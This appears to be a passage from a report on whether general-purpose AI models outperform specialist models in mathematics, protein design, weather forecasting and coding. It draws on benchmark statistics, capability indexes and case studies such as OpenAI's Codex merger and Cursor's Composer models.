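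Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 after working on it with Claude, a general-purpose model. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The mathematical expertise came partly from Alpöge. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one that seemed to allow combining two ideas. He also says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

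So general models have overtaken systems built only for mathematics, at least on the most famous problems. But these models may have had an enormous amount of mathematical training, and the proofs don't show that training on law or biology helped. Williams raises the possibility that the ability needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, a model trained only on mathematics and programming might have done just as well, but its developer would still have had to match what the largest companies spend on those fields.

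### Harmonic and Axiom

Harmonic and Axiom are start-ups that build AI for formal mathematics. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, as many as the two general models, and wrote its proofs in Lean. In December 2025, Axiom's system solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam, a contest for North American university students. It also used Lean, though it finished some problems after the time limit. At the end of 2025, specialists were about level with generalists in contests and offered proofs that a computer could check.

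Neither Harmonic nor Axiom produced the main proofs of 2026, and general models now write Lean too. Lean's checker accepts a valid proof whoever wrote it, so a specialist's proof is no more trustworthy than a generalist's. The two companies may still be better at particular jobs. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A company could make a business of writing the missing proofs and checking the formal statements, or of proving that software has no bugs. To find out which kind of system is better at proving theorems, someone would have to give both the same unsolved problems and computing budget.

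### Weather and protein structure

Weather forecasting favours specialists because its data is nothing like text. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) describes the atmosphere at a single moment with 227 measurements, such as temperature and wind at different heights, at each of about 1.04 million points around the globe. Even at one token per number, a language model would need about 236 million tokens to take in the current weather. GraphCast instead keeps each number tied to its location and passes information between neighbouring points. It has only 37 million parameters and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

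In the cost model, the transfer rate between text and weather is probably close to zero, so a weather specialist loses almost nothing by not training on text. It is also cheap to build, because decades of weather records are public and the network is small. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, began running its own AI model operationally in 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The AI model still relies on the physics-based system for its estimate of the current weather.

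Protein structure is closer to text, in that biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters. But the chain's folded shape determines much of what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape by comparing the protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold learned from shapes that scientists had measured in laboratories over decades, and articles about proteins contain little of this information.

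A scientific model can still benefit from covering neighbouring fields. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, handles DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules as well as proteins. Microsoft trained Aurora on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Both models are much narrower than ChatGPT but cover several related tasks, so there may be economies of scope within the natural sciences even if training on text adds nothing.

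### GPT-6 and protein design

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. OpenAI had earlier built a specialist protein model, GPT-4b micro, trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function.

The first laboratory experiment tested binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2 designed their three-dimensional shapes. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6 approached one target by first proposing how the binder and its target protein might fit together, then writing and running code to explore suitable shapes.

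Onava, a protein company, tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model from 2023, reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the two studies shared only three targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits on IL-17A and eight on VEGF-A, plus five on PD-L1, three on IL-7Rα and one on TrkA, the three shared targets. If Onava tested equal numbers of designs for each target, about 5% of those for the shared targets bound (9 of 193).

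The use of specialist models in the experiment also makes the 10.9% hard to interpret. Suppose GPT-6.2 produced 1,000 shapes, of which 20 would bind, and a good screening model picked 100 candidates that included 11 of the 20. The laboratory would report an 11% success rate, although only 2% of the original shapes would bind. OpenAI could measure the quality of GPT-6.2's shapes by putting them and RFdiffusion's shapes through the same sequence and screening models, for the same targets.

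In the second experiment, GPT-6 itself wrote amino acid sequences to redesign the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound the target. This task was easier because the starting proteins already worked.

OpenAI also ran tests entirely on computers, including MotifBench, in which a model must design a protein around a given structural feature. 凤凰网 reports that 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored 93% on predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, against 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L. But the general models may have memorised some benchmark answers, as oaoage notes, and RFdiffusion is an old model that already has newer versions.

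The results show that a general-purpose model can design working protein shapes without a specialist model to generate them, which many biologists would have thought unlikely a few years ago. They don't show that it can replace specialist models altogether. GPT-6 is still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, which must also be stable, safe and effective. The results also don't establish transfer from other fields, since OpenAI may have trained the GPT-6 models on a good deal of protein data.

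### Generalists that use specialist models as tools

A generalist model that can run a specialist model doesn't need to outperform it. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that two Claude models had tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) quotes the testing company, Adaptyv, as saying that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, or 27%.

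Claude used specialist models to generate these proteins. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, names RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and ESMFold among them. Claude's success rate was about two and a half times GPT-6.2's, but the targets and laboratories differed, so this is only a hint that using specialists to generate designs still works better than doing without them.

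Human specialists also contributed. Anthropic's prompt was about 30,000 tokens long and explained which tools to use, how to filter designs and which scores to trust. Horsman thinks only a couple of thousand people could have written it. The prompt resembles the contest strategy that engineers wrote for o1-ioi, and later models may need less such guidance, as o3 did. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how, by October, Anthropic was designing binders against scorpion toxins with a prompt and four follow-ups that it had developed with Citrini Research, a financial research firm.

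### Who gains when generalists use specialists

Horsman expects the advantage to go to whoever has the best specialist models, private data and experiments, and to scientists who know which drug to pursue. General models would be a convenient way to use these resources. This is plausible if several general models can run the same tools about equally well, because customers can then choose the cheapest.

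But the specialist models that Claude used are openly available, so their developers can't charge much for them. Customers would pay for a better private model, but perhaps not much. Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost at least $100,000, or about $76 per design. If a private specialist doubled the success rate, the laboratory could find the same number of binders with half as many tests. If the tests cost $100,000, that would save $50,000, or about $3,300 for each of the 15 targets, which is the most a customer who cared only about testing costs would pay. The developer could charge far more if its model found binders where the open models found none.

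The developer of a general-purpose model also has reason to make specialist models cheaper to run. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic reports that it had allowed Claude to spend up to $10,000 per target on computing. A general-purpose research model then rewrote the code of more than 30 open biology models in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. Anthropic is giving away the improved code. Cheaper specialist models make Claude more useful to biologists, but they also help rival general-purpose models that can run them.

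The generalist's developer has the stronger position if only its model can manage a long design project, or if its model can learn to do the specialists' work. GPT-6's protein results make the second possibility credible, and a developer could speed up that learning by training its model on the specialists' outputs. A private specialist is safest when its quality depends on measurements nobody else has, because a generalist can't obtain those by reasoning.

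Tools also affect competition between generalists. If a specialist model does most of the difficult work in protein design, a company with a somewhat weaker general model can offer nearly the same results by calling that specialist. A lead in general ability then matters less in biology than in mathematics, where the general model has to find the proof itself.

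## Statistical studies of whether models differ in kind or only in level

Researchers have collected many models' scores on many benchmarks and measured how much of the variation a single number for each model explains. If that number predicted a model's score in mathematics, law, medicine and every other field, there would be one capability frontier. Otherwise, models would have distinct strengths, and different companies could lead in different fields.

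### Principal component analysis

The usual method is principal component analysis. These are invented scores for four models on three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

The models average 60 on each test. The total variation in their scores, measured by adding up the squared distance of each score from 60, is 1,700. If we predict each score using only that model's average, D gets 75 on every test. The predictions for medicine are exactly right, and the eight predictions for mathematics and law are each wrong by 5 points. The squared errors add up to 200, so the models' averages explain 1,500 of the 1,700, or 88%.

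Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of test scores that explains the most variation, called the first component. In this table, the first component is the plain average. The second component explains as much of the remaining variation as possible, and here it is the mathematics score minus the law score. A component with positive weights on every test measures overall level, and one with both positive and negative weights measures relative strengths.

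Even when one component explains 88% of the variation, it can leave out differences that matter to a buyer. D is 10 points ahead of C on average but only ties with it in law. The percentage also depends on how far apart the models' averages are. If the four averages were 57, 59, 61 and 63, and the gaps between mathematics and law stayed the same, overall level would explain only 23% of the variation. A study that includes very weak models can therefore find a large general component even if the best models have distinct strengths.

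### How much one number explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 open base models from 21 families on eight tests, including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. One general component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three components explained about 97%. Within each family, a model's score on the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its training computation. Ruan and colleagues concluded that families draw on the same few capabilities and differ in how efficiently they turn computation into them. However, the models varied enormously in size, so much of the 80% may reflect differences in size.

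Later studies also found a large general component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

The share was smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used more varied and more recent tests. It started from the 39 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overall index and kept those created since 2023, along with models that had at least eight scores. The general component explained about half of the variation. The next largest was barely distinguishable from chance. It gave positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions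 of Claude, hence "Claudiness". (A negative weight means only that these models did worse than their overall level would predict.)

Most models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch filled the gaps using scores from the most similar models. This could hide unusual strengths, because it assumes that a model would also resemble those models on the tests where it has no score.

More basically, all these studies include only models that have taken many different tests, which excludes specialists such as a model that only predicts protein structures. The results therefore show how similar general language models are to each other, but not that specialists are uncompetitive.

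Researchers disagree about whether ordinary tests predict agentic performance. *PACE* (2026) argues that they should, because ordinary and agentic tests both require abilities such as planning and writing code. But *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) studied models' performance on simulated banking tasks and found that ordinary scores explained only part of the differences between models. Some models did consistently better or worse at particular parts of the work than those scores predicted.

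### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index gives each model one number even though no model has taken every test. It adapts a method that schools use to compare students who sat different exams, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone and fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21.

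The formula has only one C for each model, so the index assumes a single scale and can't by itself show that one exists. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Better evidence for a single scale is that different tests rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones, where 1 means identical rankings. But its categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures are only weak evidence about law or medicine.

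Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Comparing these figures across companies would show which companies have strengths in particular fields. The indexes can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields, because Epoch scales each one to rise at the same pace as the general index.

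Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that the choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. If models differed only in level, changing the selection would affect the estimate's precision but would not systematically favour one model. The blogger thezvi similarly writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that relative weaknesses kept down earlier Claude models' scores on Epoch's index.

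### Why scores can rise together without transfer

Epoch's post on Claudiness describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay for each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

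In the cost model from earlier in the report, a developer that doubles its budget and spreads it as before doubles its effective training in every field, even with a transfer rate of zero, so all the scores rise together. A general component could then explain nearly all the variation between old and new models, even though training in one field had not improved performance in any other.

Developers also train on similar data, which Sutskever thinks makes rival models alike. They may buy the same kinds of legal and medical tasks, and they compete on the same benchmarks. A company that prepares its model for all of those benchmarks will raise its scores on them, whether or not the model improves at anything else.

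Small differences between companies also do not establish that transfer is high. Suppose one developer spends 10% of its budget on law and a rival with the same budget spends 30%. At a transfer rate of 0.5, the rival's effective training in law is only 18% greater, but at 0.1 it is nearly twice as great. Similar scores in law would therefore be good evidence of transfer if we knew that the two had spent such different shares. If both spent 20%, their scores would be similar at any transfer rate.

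### Comparing models of similar age or size

A better test would compare models released at about the same time and trained with the same amount of computation. If models that scored higher in one field still tended to score higher in others, neither release date nor computation could explain it, though better engineering or cleaner data could. To isolate transfer, researchers would also need to know how much each model trained on each field, so they could check whether models with more mathematics training do better at law after the same legal training. Hamidieh and colleagues' study of 52 open models used training mixtures, but the largest companies keep theirs secret.

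Two studies have run part of this test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks it used. One component explained 90% of the variation in scores. It still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the part of each score that release date predicted, so the general component doesn't only reflect newer models being better. But companies release large and small models at the same time, and the small ones tend to be worse at everything, so part of the 77% may be due to size.

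The general component may also be getting weaker. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. However, the later group had only four models, and the best models were nearing full marks on some tests, where the remaining differences in scores are mostly noise.

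Krakauer also found that, after removing the general component, the remaining differences had an average correlation of −0.24 between tests. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath general ability, but subtracting the general component produces such a correlation almost automatically. A model that beats its overall level on some tests must fall below it on others, and with five equally weighted tests the average correlation has to be about −0.25.

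The competition mathematics test was grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. The two mathematics tests were in different groups, so the models' relative strengths seem to have depended more on the kind of reasoning required than on the subject.

Kearns's (2026) thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for size instead of date, using 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions, mostly puzzles and everyday reasoning. The average correlation between question sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of the number of parameters. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between question sets, but well under half. The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of computation, because two models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text.

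Kearns also reports that a single dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variation, but that a statistical model that included size produced two large factors instead, explaining 41% and 36%. This change probably came from a mathematical transformation of the scores that Kearns introduced at the same time, rather than from including size, because the same model without size gave almost the same split.

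Neither study controlled for both date and computation, and neither included much professional work. Still, they make it unlikely that the general component arises only because the samples mix old models with new ones, or large ones with small ones. Transfer could explain it, but so could similar data and better engineering.

### Differences between the leading models

Leading models can have the same overall score and still differ on particular kinds of work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its general index and its index of coding agents. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, it found that GPT-6 Astra fully met the requirements on 33.2% of tasks and Claude on 26.2%. The test covers ten fields, so GPT-6 Astra's lead looks more like a strength in handling documents than in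 any one profession. The test uses only 100 documents, so some of the gap could be chance.

Models differ much more in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and missing answers. In late 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, run at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

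Models that guess more don't necessarily know less. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. That means it guessed on about 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on only 11% of the questions it didn't get right and had the best net score, 54, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude is the better choice for users who lose less than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, and Gemini is better for users with more to lose.

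The difference appears to be mostly habit. These rates combine all the fields, so they can't show that a model is especially careful in law, for example. A low rate also doesn't indicate broad knowledge. Artificial Analysis found in September 2026 that a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Knowing when to decline takes some skill, but a developer can also lower the rate by training a model to answer only when it is more confident.

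Companies can quickly change how often their models guess. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the guessing rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low guessing rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's strong positions mainly to more right answers. A year later, a Claude model had the most right answers, and Google's models were the ones that rarely guessed.

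Guessing also affects the overall rankings. Avoiding guesses counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis' general index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a model that cut its guessing rate from 59% to 4% would gain nearly 3 points without learning anything new.

Models also differ in how they approach tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measured agents' behaviour across 12 tasks. Two Claude models and Kimi K3 planned the most, while almost every OpenAI model planned less than average. Customers may well choose a model for such behaviour, but it protects a developer from competition less than better medical or legal knowledge does, because a rival may be able to copy the behaviour in its next release.

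## What developers did with their specialist models

When an AI company sells both a general model and a specialist, its decision to keep or drop the specialist is useful evidence, because it is spending its own money and has cost figures that outsiders never see. But companies also follow fashion, and they merge or split products for reasons unrelated to training, such as making the choice less confusing for customers. Their decisions are easiest to interpret when they publish scores for both models.

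### OpenAI's Codex models

In September 2025, OpenAI began releasing versions of its GPT-5 models with extra training for programming, under the name Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026. A month later came GPT-5.4, which OpenAI described as its first mainline reasoning model to include that specialist's coding abilities. OpenAI published these scores, in percent, for both models and for GPT-5.2, the previous general model:

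| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing existing software) | 57.7 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 75.1 | 77.3 | 62.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 75.0 | 74.0 | 47.3 |
| GDPval (office work in 44 occupations) | 83.0 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Investment-banking spreadsheets | 87.3 | 79.3 | 68.4 |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 56.0 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
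| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.8 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

The coding specialist GPT-5.3-Codex stayed ahead of GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench by about two of the test's 89 tasks, although the programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, wrote that the new model beat it on all the relevant benchmarks. Cursor, the code editor company, also ran both models in its own software. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 led there on Terminal-Bench, by 66.5% to 64.8%, and on two other coding tests. OpenAI seems to have lost little or no programming performance by dropping the specialist.

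GPT-5.3-Codex was also less specialized than its name suggests. It beat the older general model by 11 points on banking spreadsheets and by 27 on operating a computer, and tied with it on office work. It did clearly worse only on financial research. Some of the gains may have come from training on programming, since building a spreadsheet model is a lot like writing a program, but GPT-5.3-Codex was also newer. It is hard to justify selling two models separately when their abilities overlap so much.

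OpenAI said it chose the new model's name partly to simplify the choice between models for Codex users. It didn't publish how it combined the two lines, or what a GPT-5.4 trained further on code alone would have scored. The merger therefore shows that one model could do both jobs with little loss in programming performance, but not that training for office work improved its programming.

### Whether separate models came back

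OpenAI did not revive the coding line with its next model, GPT-5.5. After that model came out in April 2026, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer relations, said the company no longer had a separate line for coding. Cursor later compared one of its own models on software engineering with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model. In contrast, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, had a coding model called Kimi K2.7 Code by July.

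In April 2026, OpenAI announced two specialist models, GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for people who defend computer systems. It offered both only to customers it had vetted. GPT-5.4-Cyber differs from GPT-5.4 largely in which requests it refuses, because security researchers often need help that OpenAI wouldn't want to give everyone. A company might sell such a model separately even if training on every field together were cheaper and better, so these releases are weak evidence against economies of scope.

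### How developers combine specialists in one model

Some developers train specialists that they never sell. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, described its procedure in the technical report for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025:

1. It made several copies of one pretrained model and trained each in a single field, mainly by reinforcement learning. The fields included mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, and agent work such as coding and web search.
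2. Each specialist wrote answers in its own field. DeepSeek then trained one final model on the answers from all of them, which is a form of distillation.
3. The final model went through another round of reinforcement learning that covered reasoning, agent work and human preferences together.

DeepSeek reported that the combined model was only marginally worse than the specialists after distillation, and that the last round effectively closed the gap. It didn't report the size of the gap in points.

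One weakness of this method is that the student studies only its teachers' answers. If it makes a mistake of its own, it may never have seen how to recover. Xiaomi, the electronics company, dealt with this in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model released the same month. The student writes its own answer, and the specialist for that field grades it token by token. The reward for each token is

reward = log(p_teacher / p_student)

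where each p is the probability that the model in question gave to that token. Suppose the student chose a word to which it had given a probability of 0.2. If the teacher would have given the word 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. The student thus gets feedback on every word of its own attempt, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give it one score at the end. (Xiaomi combined the two kinds of reward.)

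Xiaomi reported that the combined model matched or slightly beat its best teacher on competition mathematics and programming problems. It scored less than a point below the best teacher in software engineering and about four points below in creative writing. For its V4 models in 2026, DeepSeek replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with a similar method.

Xiaomi trained specialists first because improving one skill tended to weaken others, a problem Li and colleagues also saw in their small experiments. This interference seems to happen mostly while the model is learning by trial and error. The distillation results suggest that limited capacity is not the main cause, at least at this scale, because a single model could hold nearly everything the specialists had learned.

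Training specialists separately lets several teams work at once and choose different settings for each field, so the practice alone doesn't prove that fields conflict. DeepSeek also finished training V3.2 with many fields in a single run.

The developer still pays for reinforcement learning in every field. Suppose pretraining costs 100, reinforcement learning costs 10 in each of six fields, and distillation costs 3. The combined model costs 100 + 60 + 3 = 163. Six companies that each pretrained their own model and trained it in one field would spend 660 in total, so the degree of scope is (660 − 163) / 163, or about 3. All of the saving comes from sharing the pretraining, since the training after it costs 63 for the combined model and 60 for the six specialists. A rival with a free open-weight base could match the combined model in one field for 10.

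That rival would have trouble staying ahead, though. If the generalist's developer also spends 10 on the field, it can train an equally good specialist and add its abilities to the general model with hardly any loss. Developers therefore train more specialists than they sell, and a general model's strength in law or mathematics may come from a specialist that was never released.

### Claude Mythos Preview and software security

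In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave only selected organisations access. Anthropic said these abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that it had not explicitly trained the model for them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that targeted training played a part.

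Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, and its explanation is plausible. Finding a flaw mostly takes the skills of a good programmer: reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does in unusual circumstances, and testing a guess. A model that can also work for hours without losing track should be better at it, whatever it was trained on.

But Anthropic hasn't published its list of training tasks, and "explicitly" is ambiguous. Training a model to find and repair bugs teaches it much of what it needs for security, even if nobody labels the tasks that way. Anthropic also has reasons to prefer its own account, since few companies would want to say they had deliberately taught a model to attack software. Millidge, however, is inferring the training from the outside, and a sharp rise in one ability doesn't prove that the training targeted it. When a task takes many steps, a modest improvement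 at each step can raise the success rate a lot. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36%.

Both accounts may be partly right. Anthropic could help distinguish between them by disclosing how much of the training involved security, or by training a copy without security tasks. If the ability came from general training, that would be good evidence of transfer between programming and security, which are closely related, but weak evidence of transfer between programming and law. If Millidge is right, Mythos is another general model that got a specialist skill through specialist training. Either way, a company that sells only a security model now has to compete with a general model in its own field.

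### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's case is the best documented because the company trained a specialist, published its methods and scores, and then helped train a generalist. Cursor began by selling a code editor that gave customers access to other companies' models. It released its own coding model, Composer, in late 2025. Cursor says Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the original, and that Composer 2, released in March 2026, added continued pretraining.

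Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model that uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi after outsiders had reported it, and said that Cursor had access under a commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor chose Kimi for its knowledge of code, its ability to track what a program is doing, and how efficiently it would run, according to the technical report.

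Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on data that was mostly code. Most of this training used passages of up to 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase raised the limit to 256,000 so that the model could work with large projects. Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks. To check that the extra pretraining was worthwhile, the team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, followed by the same reinforcement learning. Copies that were better at predicting Cursor's own code after the extra pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning.

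The second stage was reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing bugs and adding features. The model worked in copies of real software projects, with the same tools it would have in Cursor's editor. It made several attempts at each task before moving on and never returned to a task, and the tasks got harder as training went on. Cursor rewarded it for style and clear communication as well as for correct code. When bad habits appeared, such as leaving long trains of thought in code comments, the team sometimes added rewards to discourage them.

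A penalty for effort taught the model to be quick on easy tasks:

penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted count of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the model loses 2 points for the first 3 units of effort, another 2 for the next 5, and 2 more for the next 7. A few wasted steps therefore matter on a simple request but hardly at all on a task that takes hundreds of steps.

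Cursor reports that both Composer's average score and its best score from several attempts rose during training. This suggests that Composer, unlike the model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

These are the scores before and after Cursor's training, in percent, with two general models for comparison:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
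|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer's gain over Kimi was by far the largest on Cursor's own test. The table shows a gain of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, but Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi in its own setup, which would leave a gain of less than a point. Part of the 8.6 points may come from running Kimi in software that Composer had been trained in.

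CursorBench probably resembles real work. Its tasks come from Cursor's engineers, whose requests are short and vague, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in the two public tests that Cursor compared it with. But Composer also trained on similar tasks with the same tools, so CursorBench is a better measure of how well the model suits Cursor's product than of general programming skill. Cursor's customers would mostly care about how well it works in the product.

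### What specialisation bought

Composer 2.5 used the same base with more specialist training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. Cursor also gave the model written hints during training, for example when it had called a tool incorrectly, and taught it to produce the better answer without the hint. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's computing went into this additional training. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used almost six times as much computing to specialise the model as Moonshot had used to make the base. An open base makes it cheaper to start, but Cursor still had to pay for most of the training.

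Cursor published these results in July 2026 on a harder version of CursorBench:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Fable 5, medium effort | 69.8% | $8.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 59.2% | $2.22 |
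| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6% | $1.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored within two points of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, and cost a twentieth as much as Opus 4.7 and an eighth as much as GPT-5.5. It scored about twice as high as its base model and beat Moonshot's newer models, including the one made for code, by more than 10 points. Medical developers rarely achieved comparable results. Unlike BioMistral's developers, Cursor gained far more from its own training than it would have from waiting for the next version of its base model.

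Several differences could explain that. Reinforcement learning works well for coding because programs can be run and tested. Cursor also spent far more than the medical teams and could learn from its customers. It has used real user interactions as a reward signal for Composer and released improved versions several times a day.

The costs in the table are list prices, so they make the specialist look more efficient than it is. Composer 2.5 is the same size as Kimi K2.5 and used about 60% more tokens per task, yet it appears 37% cheaper. Cursor sets Composer's price and may accept a lower margin or none.

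Independent tests found similar results but a smaller gap in cost. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63, compared with 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at high settings. *The Batch* reports that Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus cost $4.14. Composer did much worse than GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, scoring 69.3% against 82.7%.

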